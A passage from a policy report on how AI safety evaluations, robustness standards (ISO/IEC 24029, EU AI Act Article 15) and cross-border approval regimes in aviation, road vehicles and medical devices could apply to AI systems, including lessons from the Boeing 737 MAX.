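The institutes tested these models from the outside, by giving them tasks and looking at what they did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research centre GovAI, argues that this misses risks that depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes this arrangement as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

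In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors on 16 November. But he judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Even full access might not be enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Evaluators working inside a company still have to choose what to measure and be free to publish what they find. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out what this would take. They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff, and payment that does not depend on their findings. They also want companies to give up control over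 what evaluators publish, apart from short delays to remove sensitive material, and not to retaliate over unwelcome findings.

These conditions would make reporting more honest but would not make findings comparable. The Korean and Singaporean institutes were independent of the developers, worked closely together and used the same models, yet their headline figures differed by a factor of five. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes that readers of any safety evaluation ask what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Singapore's 40 per cent supports a claim about Model A in Singapore's scaffolding, but not about every product that a company might build on Model A.

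If the two countries had agreed beforehand on a pass mark of 20 per cent, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea, and they would have been arguing about test software. This is the best reply to the complaint that the joint exercises never reach a verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar point about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring that risk.

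Methods may never settle, which weakens this reply. The first written guidance appeared a year after the July 2025 exercise and still leaves out agents, which companies have kept releasing. Jake Taylor, who set up the US centre, warns in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. If governments wait for complete agreement on methods, they may always be judging the previous generation of products.

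Korea and Singapore got very different scores but ranked the models in the same order by fully safe runs, so institutes could publish comparisons between named models before they agree on an absolute standard. They could also set a pass mark for one narrow use at a time. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute recommends that evaluators first decide which decision a test should inform and what result would change that decision.

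The refund scenario would be a manageable place to start. The two governments could agree on one set-up and commit not to buy any refund agent that leaks customer data more than once in a hundred jobs. Each institute ran each model ten times per scenario, which would be far too few for this test, because ten runs without a leak show only that the true rate is probably below 26 per cent. By the 3/p rule, the institutes would need about 300 runs without a leak, and people would have to check many of them until judge models become more reliable.

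## What do the general technical standards settle?

Korea and Singapore could agree on how to test a refund agent, but the ten members of the International Network would need 45 such agreements to cover every pair for that one product. An international standard replaces these agreements with a single text. Most international standards for AI come from SC 42, a joint committee of two Geneva-based bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 countries as full members, 26 as observers and more than 800 experts. Unlike the International Network, SC 42 includes China, which leads one of its working groups.

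### How a standard is made and gains force

A national standards body, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany, usually proposes a standard. If enough of the committee's members approve and promise to supply experts, a working group writes a draft and the members comment on it. All the national bodies in ISO and IEC then have twelve weeks to vote on a revised draft, with one vote per country. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's full members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. One of the robustness standards, ISO/IEC (2023), went through this vote between July and October 2022 and was published in August 2023.

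The ISO/IEC committee on AI can make decisions without its members being unanimous. In October 2024 it extended a project on classifying AI methods by nine months, to April 2027, although the United Kingdom objected (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of text. A technical report (TR) describes what experts know and contains no requirements. A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, and because it goes through fewer votes than a full international standard, it suits a subject that is still developing.

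These texts are voluntary until someone else makes them binding. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, and a court can treat it as evidence of good practice. A country can also adopt a text as its own. India did this with the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469 : 2024* (2024), which reproduces an ISO/IEC report on AI and safety unchanged. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

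Under trade law, members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A government that creates its own test for imported software may therefore have to explain why the international one was unsuitable.

### What a tester does under ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), sorts methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data, and formal methods prove a property mathematically. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on expert judgement, so a second tester may not get the same result.

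The second part covers formal methods. A tester describes the network as a mathematical function and states a requirement, for example that a picture correctly labelled "car" keeps its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees. Software then proves the requirement, finds a counterexample or reaches no conclusion. Like the certificates described earlier, such a proof normally holds for only one picture. ISO/IEC note that a guarantee over all inputs is easier to specify where each input has a plain meaning, as in collision avoidance for aircraft.

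The third part covers statistical methods, the most common kind. ISO/IEC circulated a draft in December 2025, and the vote closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Suppose a company wants to know whether its sign reader is robust to rain. Under the draft, its tester would begin by describing the domain, the range of inputs the system is meant to handle, including the types of road, the light and the amount of rain. If the company never intended the system for snow, snow is outside the domain and needs a separate assessment.

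The tester then states how the system should behave. A sign reader should give the same answer in the rain, a property called stability. A program that estimates distances might be allowed to change its answer by a limited amount. The company also has to choose a measure and a threshold before the test and justify them in writing. In this example, it allows accuracy to fall by at most 6 percentage points.

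The tester needs pictures of signs in dry and rainy weather that are otherwise similar, or can add artificial rain to the dry pictures. The tester measures the effect of rain alone, then of rain combined with other likely disturbances, such as darkness. If the sign reader gets 96 per cent right in dry weather and 91 per cent in rain, the drop of 5 points is below the threshold, so the system counts as robust to rain under the draft.

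The company records how it chose the data and should test again if it compresses the network to fit a car's computer. It must also keep checking the system while it is in use, more often if the risk is high.

This procedure would prevent several of the problems in the governments' joint tests. A company could not choose its threshold after seeing the result, and an inspector could find out what "rain" meant in the test. But another company could follow the draft just as correctly, get identical results, and have to conclude that its sign reader was not robust because it had set its threshold at 4 points.

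A model that passes the test can also be less accurate in the rain than one that fails. If the threshold is a drop of 5 points, a model that falls from 96 to 90 per cent fails, while one that falls from 85 to 82 per cent passes. A buyer therefore needs the accuracy figures as well as the pass or fail result. The draft also sets no minimum number of pictures. With 500 of each kind, a measured drop of 5 points is compatible with a true drop of about 2 to 8 points.

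The draft is even less specific about deliberate attacks. It suggests measuring how often the model fails when an attacker can change the input by up to a fixed amount, but it does not specify the amount and lists both single-step and multi-step attacks as suitable. These two kinds of attack can give very different scores, as they did on ResNet-50, so two laboratories could follow the draft, test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

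### Functional safety and AI testing

Functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508, concerns electronic systems that have to act correctly to prevent harm. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) distinguishes three ways AI can be involved. AI can perform the safety function itself, for example by stopping a factory press when a camera detects a hand. A conventional device can guard a machine that AI controls, as when a light beam cuts the power to a robot. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function.

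TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check the first class with existing safety standards. For the second, those standards are not enough, but other known methods can fill the gap. For the third, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. Engineers can use this classification to decide when they need a conventional guard. But TR 5469 is only a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a company must meet.

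Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN (2025) describes it as intended for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so it could tie its requirements for AI to the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. The committee's September 2025 plan allowed up to three years for publication.

A separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, adapts ordinary software testing to AI. Its overview (ISO/IEC, 2025) bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. Other parts will cover red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and systems that generate text. Singapore proposed the part on text systems, which EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls the first international standard of its kind for generative AI.

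The table combines publication dates with the stages that ISO listed in June 2026.

| Text | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness methods | Published March 2021 |
| 24029-2 | Formal methods | Published August 2023 |
| 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft, vote closed April 2026 |
| TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Published January 2024 |
| TS 22440, three parts | Functional safety requirements, guidance and examples | Committee drafts |
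| TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Sent back to the committee in October 2025, new draft at the approval stage |
| TS 42119-7 and 42119-8 | Red teaming, text-generating systems | Early drafting |

Companies can already be certified under another SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so a well-managed company could hold one and still sell a fragile product.

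### Article 15 and the European standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes robustness a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. It does not apply to military systems. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but gives no figures. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. Developers must also take appropriate measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and other attacks.

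The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will review each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, list it in the EU's Official Journal. Following a standard gives a company the presumption of conformity only after the standard is listed.

The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

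The standard on robustness, prEN 18229-2, will miss even that date. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the German edition of the draft to January 2027. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

The EU has also postponed the duties, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. If the robustness draft comes out in January 2027, that leaves eleven months until December 2027 for comments, a vote, publication, the Commission's review and any changes companies have to make to their products.

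One European standard, EN 18286, took legal effect in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. It covers a company's quality management system, so complying with it helps show that the company has a procedure for testing robustness, but not that the product passed a demanding test.

The robustness standard may not supply a number either. A notice from Serbia's standards body, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), describes the standard's contents as "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning they apply across all sectors. The cybersecurity draft is more promising, because its summary offers objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal.

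The Act requires an appropriate level of robustness, but the general standards set no number, so the developer decides what level is appropriate. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the developer also carries out the conformity assessment, which is the check that a product meets the requirements. An authority can challenge the result later, but it would have no agreed figure to cite when arguing that the developer's threshold was too lenient.

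The Act does help in one respect, by requiring the instructions for use to state the level of robustness against which the developer tested the system. A hospital or a city could then compare the levels two suppliers declare, provided both used the same test. This would benefit buyers who cannot otherwise tell robust products from fragile ones, even if nobody set a minimum level.

### Why there is no pass mark

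The right threshold for robustness depends on the use. The first part of the 24029 series calls robustness evaluation "case-specific", and the draft of the third tells organisations to base thresholds on the task and its context. No single number would suit every use. Misreading one label in twenty on a rainy day may be acceptable for a machine that sorts parcels, because a misdirected parcel can be sent back, but a car that misses one stop sign in twenty will soon hit somebody.

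However, IEC 61508 sets numerical targets even though it covers many industries. The user chooses a level according to the risk, and each level has a fixed target. For equipment that works continuously, the targets range from fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to fewer than one in 100 million. Differences between uses therefore explain why SC 42 has not set a single pass mark, but not why it has not set several.

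Critics offer another explanation, that companies dominate the committees and prefer rules they cannot fail. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in 2025 that just over half the members of the European AI standards committee represented companies or consultancies. Employers can pay for staff to attend years of meetings, which a consumer group cannot afford. ISO lists Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among the organisations linked to SC 42, but they can only comment on drafts, while national bodies vote. SC 42's own plan lists consumers and wider society among the groups the committee has been trying to involve more.

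Standards can set numerical requirements even when manufacturers have the chance to resist them. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, sets conditions on the distance between a person and a moving robot. *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searched for simulated situations in which a robot broke this rule. In one, speeding up a conveyor belt from 0.1 to 0.5 metres a second led the robot to come too close to the worker. The rule makes it clear whether the whole machine complies, but the researchers had no comparable rule for the neural network that watched the worker's hands, and they called adequacy criteria for such components an open issue.

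This suggests a third explanation, that the measurements are not yet good enough to support a limit. Unlike a distance in metres, a robustness score can change with the attack or the test software. According to the draft of 24029-3, two of its five approaches are suitable only for comparing models, not for judging one in isolation. Certifiers have been cautious for similar reasons. When the inspection company TÜV Austria proposed a certificate for machine learning, it limited the scheme to low-risk uses. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) described certification of autonomous robots that share a workspace with people as still some time away.

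The gap probably exists mainly because measurement is still immature, since even independent researchers and government institutes have not produced thresholds that SC 42 could have copied. But outsiders cannot rule out industry pressure, because only people with an account can read SC 42's working documents. If a company persuaded a working group to delete a number, the public would see only the final text, with the number already removed.

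A standards committee also has no mandate to decide how many injuries a society will accept in return for a useful machine, because that is a political question. A legislature could set the tolerable risk for a given use and leave the committee to devise a test of whether a product meets it. Article 15 does not set a tolerable risk, so Europe's standards writers have no target to work from.

The higher levels of IEC 61508 require stricter development and testing methods as well as lower failure rates. A standard for neural networks could also prescribe methods for each level, so it would not depend on perfect measurement. The lowest level might require tests with random noise, the next a specified set of strong attacks, and the highest a formal proof for critical properties or a separate conventional safeguard. Two companies claiming the same level would then have met the same requirements,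 although this would not prove that their systems were safe.

The missing numbers also weaken standards as a tool of international trade. If one country allows a drop of 1 point in the rain and another allows 10, both can say they follow ISO/IEC 24029. An exporter who objects to the stricter limit cannot use the standard to show that it is unreasonable.

### Can standards keep up with the models?

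TS 42119-2, the overview of AI testing, took three years and eight months from project registration in February 2022 to publication in November 2025. ChatGPT appeared nine months after work began. Work on functional safety is moving at a similar pace. ISO/IEC (2024) registered the first part of TS 22440 in May 2024, and it was still a committee draft in June 2026. By comparison, evaluators of DeepSeek's models moved from testing R1-0528 in September 2025 to testing V4.1 Flash in October 2026.

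This comparison is a little unfair, because a good method outlasts the products it tests. The procedure for the sign reader would work just as well on a network designed next year. Leaving out numerical thresholds helps, because they could become outdated. Lists of attacks go out of date much faster, and a standard that had settled on the single-step attack would already be out of date. The procedure fits AI agents poorly, because an agent's inputs include whatever it finds on the web, a domain its maker can hardly describe in advance.

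Those who want faster standards favour technical specifications, which skip the worldwide vote and which ISO and IEC normally review after three years instead of five. SC 42 has chosen this format for both TS 22440 and the testing series, which includes TS 42119-2 and TS 42119-3. So far it has not made the work quick, and ISO/IEC (2025) had to send TS 42119-3 back to the committee. Most of the time goes on getting experts from dozens of countries to agree on a text, which both formats require.

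It might be better to split the text into a standard that describes the procedure and the levels, and a separate list, revised every year, that names the attacks, test pictures and pass marks for each level. Researchers already maintain something similar in RobustBench, but it has fallen behind, so someone would have to be paid to keep the official list current. Yearly revision would also favour those who can afford to attend every meeting, and the pass mark might change before a small country's laboratory had learned to run the previous test.

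## How do aviation, road transport and medicine handle it across borders?

In most countries, nobody may sell an airliner, a car or a high-risk medical device until an authority, or a body acting under its rules, has approved it. The general technical standards do not set a pass mark, but in these sectors an official has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Getting separate approval in each country is expensive, so manufacturers have a reason to want countries to accept one another's decisions.

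### How an approved aircraft crosses borders

The authority in a manufacturer's home region examines each new aircraft design and issues a type certificate, which states that the design meets the safety rules. That authority is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. A country whose airlines want to register the aircraft issues its own certificate but does not repeat all the work. Under the EU–US aviation safety agreement, in force since 2011, the second authority accepts most of the first one's findings and concentrates on new features and on points where the two sets of rules differ.

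The FAA and EASA can rely on each other's findings partly because they use the same technical standards. The standard for aircraft software is published as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, and both authorities accept either version. When the FAA reports that a company has met the standard, EASA knows what the company had to do.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The fault lay in the specification of MCAS, a conventional program that used no machine learning. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and it used only one such sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS, working as specified, pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

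The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017. As it had long done, it let Boeing employees do much of the detailed checking on its behalf. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and the FAA staff who decided what pilots should be taught did not learn of the change. Boeing also presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, on a type of aircraft that regulators had known since the 1960s, so foreign authorities had little reason to choose it for closer examination.

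Europe and Canada had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it gave the FAA. The national certificates all depended on this same incomplete analysis of MCAS, so they were not independent checks of it.

Countries normally follow the aviation authority that certified an aircraft's design, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the 737 MAX, was among the last to ground it after its second crash. China grounded its fleet on 11 March 2019, the day after the crash. That day, the FAA told other authorities that the aircraft was still airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU stopped it from flying on 12 March, and Canada and the United States followed on 13 March.

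Other regulators also decided for themselves when the repaired Boeing 737 MAX could return to service. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021, after its own review, which covered the rest of the flight controls as well as MCAS. EASA and Canada let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the American procedure did not include. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

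The authorities still recognize each other's approvals but now examine them more closely before relying on them. EASA's director promised that the agency would be more deeply involved in American projects. In December 2020 the US Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and tightened supervision of the company employees who check designs for the FAA.

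### Which learned functions aviation would admit

Since 2019 a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing the equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Developers must also freeze the model before it enters service, which excludes models that keep learning in use. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a later edition.

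The draft also limits how dangerous a failure can be. Aviation grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. The table lists these grades with the failure rates regulators normally associate with each effect, and the last column applies the 3/p rule to those rates.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target failure rate per flight hour | First edition of ED-324 | Failure-free hours needed |
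|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft or many deaths | Below 1 in a billion | Excluded | 3 billion |
| B | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Below 1 in 10 million | Excluded | 30 million |
| C | Possible injuries, much more work for the crew | Below 1 in 100,000 | Admitted | 300,000 |
| D | Slight loss of safety | Below 1 in 1,000 | Admitted | 3,000 |

Testing also becomes impractical at roughly the line between B and C. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would log 300,000 hours in a year, but would take a century to log 30 million. The target rates apply to failure of the whole system, so an independent backup could reduce the testing needed for the learned part.

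Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists cameras that detect runways or other aircraft among the uses EASA has considered. A system that only pointed out the runway to a pilot might qualify for level C, but one that landed the aircraft by itself almost certainly would not, because a mistake could kill everyone on board.

These limits protect passengers only if the manufacturer grades the function correctly. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the category that corresponds to level C, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. If a company similarly underrated the severity of a failure in a learned function, that function could fall within the standard when it should have been excluded. The second authority therefore needs to see how the manufacturer chose the grade as well as how it tested the model.

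The avionics company Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins chose it for a first attempt because a pilot reviews every recommendation, which puts it in level D. As evidence, the company described the network's intended operating conditions, the origin of its training data and how it was trained, and submitted test results. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

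EASA is writing general rules first, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. They also disagree about the joint standard, which the FAA thinks concentrates too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. EASA asks for something similar in its own guidance, including numerical limits on how much worse a model may do on new data. Its main concern about the standard is whether it will be ready in time.

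If the disagreement lasts, a company may have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the extra cost would keep machine learning out of aircraft. They work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, which want to sell such products and so have an interest in a single procedure. But the Boeing 737 MAX is a reason for regulators to keep some duplication, since a second examination is useful only if it does not rely entirely on the first.

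The committee drafting ED-324 received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is covering in separate reports. A company could therefore meet the standard without showing that its runway detector resists an adversarial example painted on the tarmac.

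EASA's binding rules are further off. It published a first proposal in November 2025, which a group including the FAA and Boeing helped to develop, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments or published its planned second proposal, which would apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA has also published non-binding draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate without a person present.

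### Driverless cars and the safety case

Mutual recognition of approvals is stricter for cars than for aircraft. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a national authority checks a vehicle or part against a shared UN regulation and grants type approval. Other countries that apply the regulation must then accept the approval without repeating the tests. For example, a headlamp approved in the Netherlands carries an E and the number 4, and a German inspector needs no further proof that it meets the regulation.

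The United States, Canada and China are not among the 62 parties. They belong to a second agreement, from 1998, whose members write common technical rules but do not have to accept one another's approvals. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which manages both agreements, adopted identical rules for driverless vehicles under each, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Officials expect the rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, to take effect in January 2027. They do not cover driver assistance, so they would not have applied to the Tesla in the Arizona crash.

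A manufacturer has to show in a safety case that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft version of this requirement. The manufacturer first states the operating conditions, then lists the hazards and explains how the system deals with each one. For low sun, it might claim that the car detects glare and slows down before it can no longer detect the road, and support this with simulations, track tests and drives on public roads. It also has to show that the simulations are realistic enough to trust. The authority can audit the manufacturer or demand more tests. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety problems.

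The rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But they set no numerical threshold. They also require that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which no examiner can verify in a finite test. In the forum's records, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese delegate explained that the rules depend less on pass/fail tests than on the safety case, on the company's safety management and on monitoring in use.

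This makes mutual recognition harder. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, whereas two laboratories that measure the same headlamp should get nearly the same brightness. A manufacturer can choose where to apply, so it has a reason to choose a lenient authority, whose judgement other countries would then have to accept.

In January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the powers that the draft rules gave to approval authorities would also extend to authorities receiving a vehicle approved elsewhere. The British delegate replied that the provision applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Receiving countries can still act against vehicles that do not match their approval, but they may know less about the evidence behind it, as Europe did with MCAS. The group that drafted the rules has listed a review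 of mutual recognition as further work, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for the group's final amendments.

The authorities also lack experience with learned software. In a proposal published in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), Britain and Germany warned that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop such software. The forum set up a group to write guidance, but its formal document is not due until June 2027, five months after the driverless rules are expected to take effect.

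The texts the group is reviewing include ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on AI in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. It extends two existing standards, ISO 26262 on faults and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault, such as sun glare. Engineers start with a safety requirement for the whole vehicle and work out what the learned component must do to meet it. They then set requirements for the training data, gather test evidence and plan how to monitor the component after release. This process would give an examiner a more orderly file, but ISO/PAS 8800 has no general pass mark either.

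### Approval before sale and self-certification

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and they don't need government approval before sale. NHTSA can test the vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. By law, the federal standards must be specific and objective. The UN rules are not specific or objective, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy them into its regulations, although it voted for them.

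No US federal standard yet covers how a driverless system should drive. The Trump administration was working on such requirements in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA expects to choose driving skills it can assess in repeatable tests, so it will face the same measurement problem that led the UN group to rely on safety cases.

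Approval before sale forces a company to produce its evidence before it exposes the public to the product. But this works only if the examiner asks the right questions, and an examiner might well have missed the problem with closed freeway lanes that later led Waymo to recall its fleet. Self-certification let Waymo build the best driving record in the industry, but it exposed the public to risk in the meantime. Robustness problems often appear only in use, so under either system a regulator needs the power to intervene once a product is in use.

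China requires approval under its own rules. Its mandatory standard for automated driving, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Chinese delegate had said that the country's regulation was based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions. An American or European company could therefore reuse much of its safety case in China but would still need Chinese approval.

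### Medical software that keeps changing

Medical regulators mostly share methods and inspections but make the final decisions themselves. Under a joint audit programme, the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can use the same inspection of a manufacturer's quality system. Singapore shortens its own review of a device if certain foreign regulators have already approved it. Some jurisdictions fully recognise each other's assessments, but these arrangements can end for political reasons. The EU and Switzerland stopped accepting each other's assessments of medical devices in May 2021 after a dispute over a broader treaty.

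The main global group is the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which includes the United States, the EU and China. In January 2025 it issued ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, based on a 2021 text by the American, Canadian and British regulators. The principles include keeping training and test data separate, testing on data that represent the intended patients, and judging how well the doctor and the software perform together. Following them would make a developer more likely to discover that scan-reading software trained at a university hospital did badly on rural patients. But the principles are voluntary and set no minimum accuracy, so two regulators could apply them to the same device and reach different decisions.

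Medicine has gone further than the other two sectors in dealing with updates. Normally a manufacturer needs new approval for a change that could significantly affect safety, which discourages retraining a model even when better data become available. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI.

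Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumours on scans and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan describes the change, which is retraining the software on scans from the new machines. The plan then sets out a procedure for testing each new version. For example, the version might have to find at least 92 per cent of the tumours in a fresh set of scans and do no worse than the old version for any listed group of patients. Finally, the company assesses the risks of the change and how the procedure controls them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company needs no new application to release versions that pass, but it would need one to use the software on children or for another disease.

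The plan should also limit how many versions the company may try. If 20 inadequate versions each had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 88 per cent of the time.

Such a plan partly solves the problem that software updates make an old safety record less relevant. The new version has no record of its own, but it has passed a test that the regulator approved in advance. The plan can also cover software that updates itself, if each update stays within the agreed limits. It works best when the developer can predict what will change. It helps less across borders, because one regulator's approval does not bind another. Hospitals in two countries could run different versions of the same product, which would make their results harder to pool. The American, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles for these plans in 2023, but each still approves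 them separately.

### How far this carries to general-purpose models

Cooperation has gone furthest where each product does a narrow job, regulators can legally stop its use and accidents are visible. An air crash makes news worldwide, and investigators can usually find the cause. When software misses a tumour, the outcome may look like ordinary bad luck, which helps to explain why medical regulators have less shared experience. Other causes may matter as much. Only a few companies make large airliners, and aircraft fly over other countries, so every government has a direct interest in how its neighbours certify aircraft.

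General-purpose models meet few of these conditions. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask an applicant "What should the system not be used for?" Collins can answer this easily for a network that recommends altitudes. The developer of a general-purpose language model can publish a list of forbidden uses, but it cannot describe or test all the permitted ones. Companies also train the leading models partly by reinforcement learning, which alone would exclude those models from the first edition of ED-324. EASA's first proposal also leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

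Regulators could approve only the products that contain language models, since people mostly use the models in products with a definite purpose, such as a refund agent or an assistant that drafts hospital letters. Aviation offers a useful precedent for assessing the model as well. An aircraft engine gets its own type certificate with stated operating limits, and the aircraft manufacturer then has to show that its design stays within them. Similarly, the developer of a language model could state which versions it had tested, under what conditions and against which attacks. A hospital supplier would build on that evidence and test its own product.

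The engine comparison works only if the developer can state limits that hold. An engine maker can measure thrust at a given temperature, but testers regularly find new ways around a language model's safeguards. The model may also change every few months, so the product maker would need either a frozen version or something like the FDA's change plans. Many uses, such as writing software or running an office, have no sector regulator to approve them. For products that have one, this approach is still probably the most promising, because it uses existing legal powers and international agreements.

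Regulators would also find it harder to withdraw a general-purpose model than an aircraft. China could ground the Boeing 737 MAX within a day because it controlled the airlines, but no authority can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Mutual recognition lets a company obtain one approval instead of many. Few countries require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, so most developers would not benefit from mutual recognition unless more governments introduced that requirement.

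## How would failures be reported across borders?

Authorities depend on reports to learn about failures that no examiner anticipated, especially in products that need no approval before sale.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the pilots at TWA.

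To prevent a crash like that, a reporting system needs a shared definition of what to report, a rule for when to report it, and someone to receive the report. It also needs protection for the person reporting, analysts who can work out what happened, and a way to warn everyone else at risk. Aviation handles accidents and near misses separately, with different arrangements at almost every step.

### Compulsory investigation of accidents

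The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. An accident is an event during a flight in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is badly damaged or missing. The rules also cover serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable. Either event triggers the duty to report, regardless of the airline's wishes.

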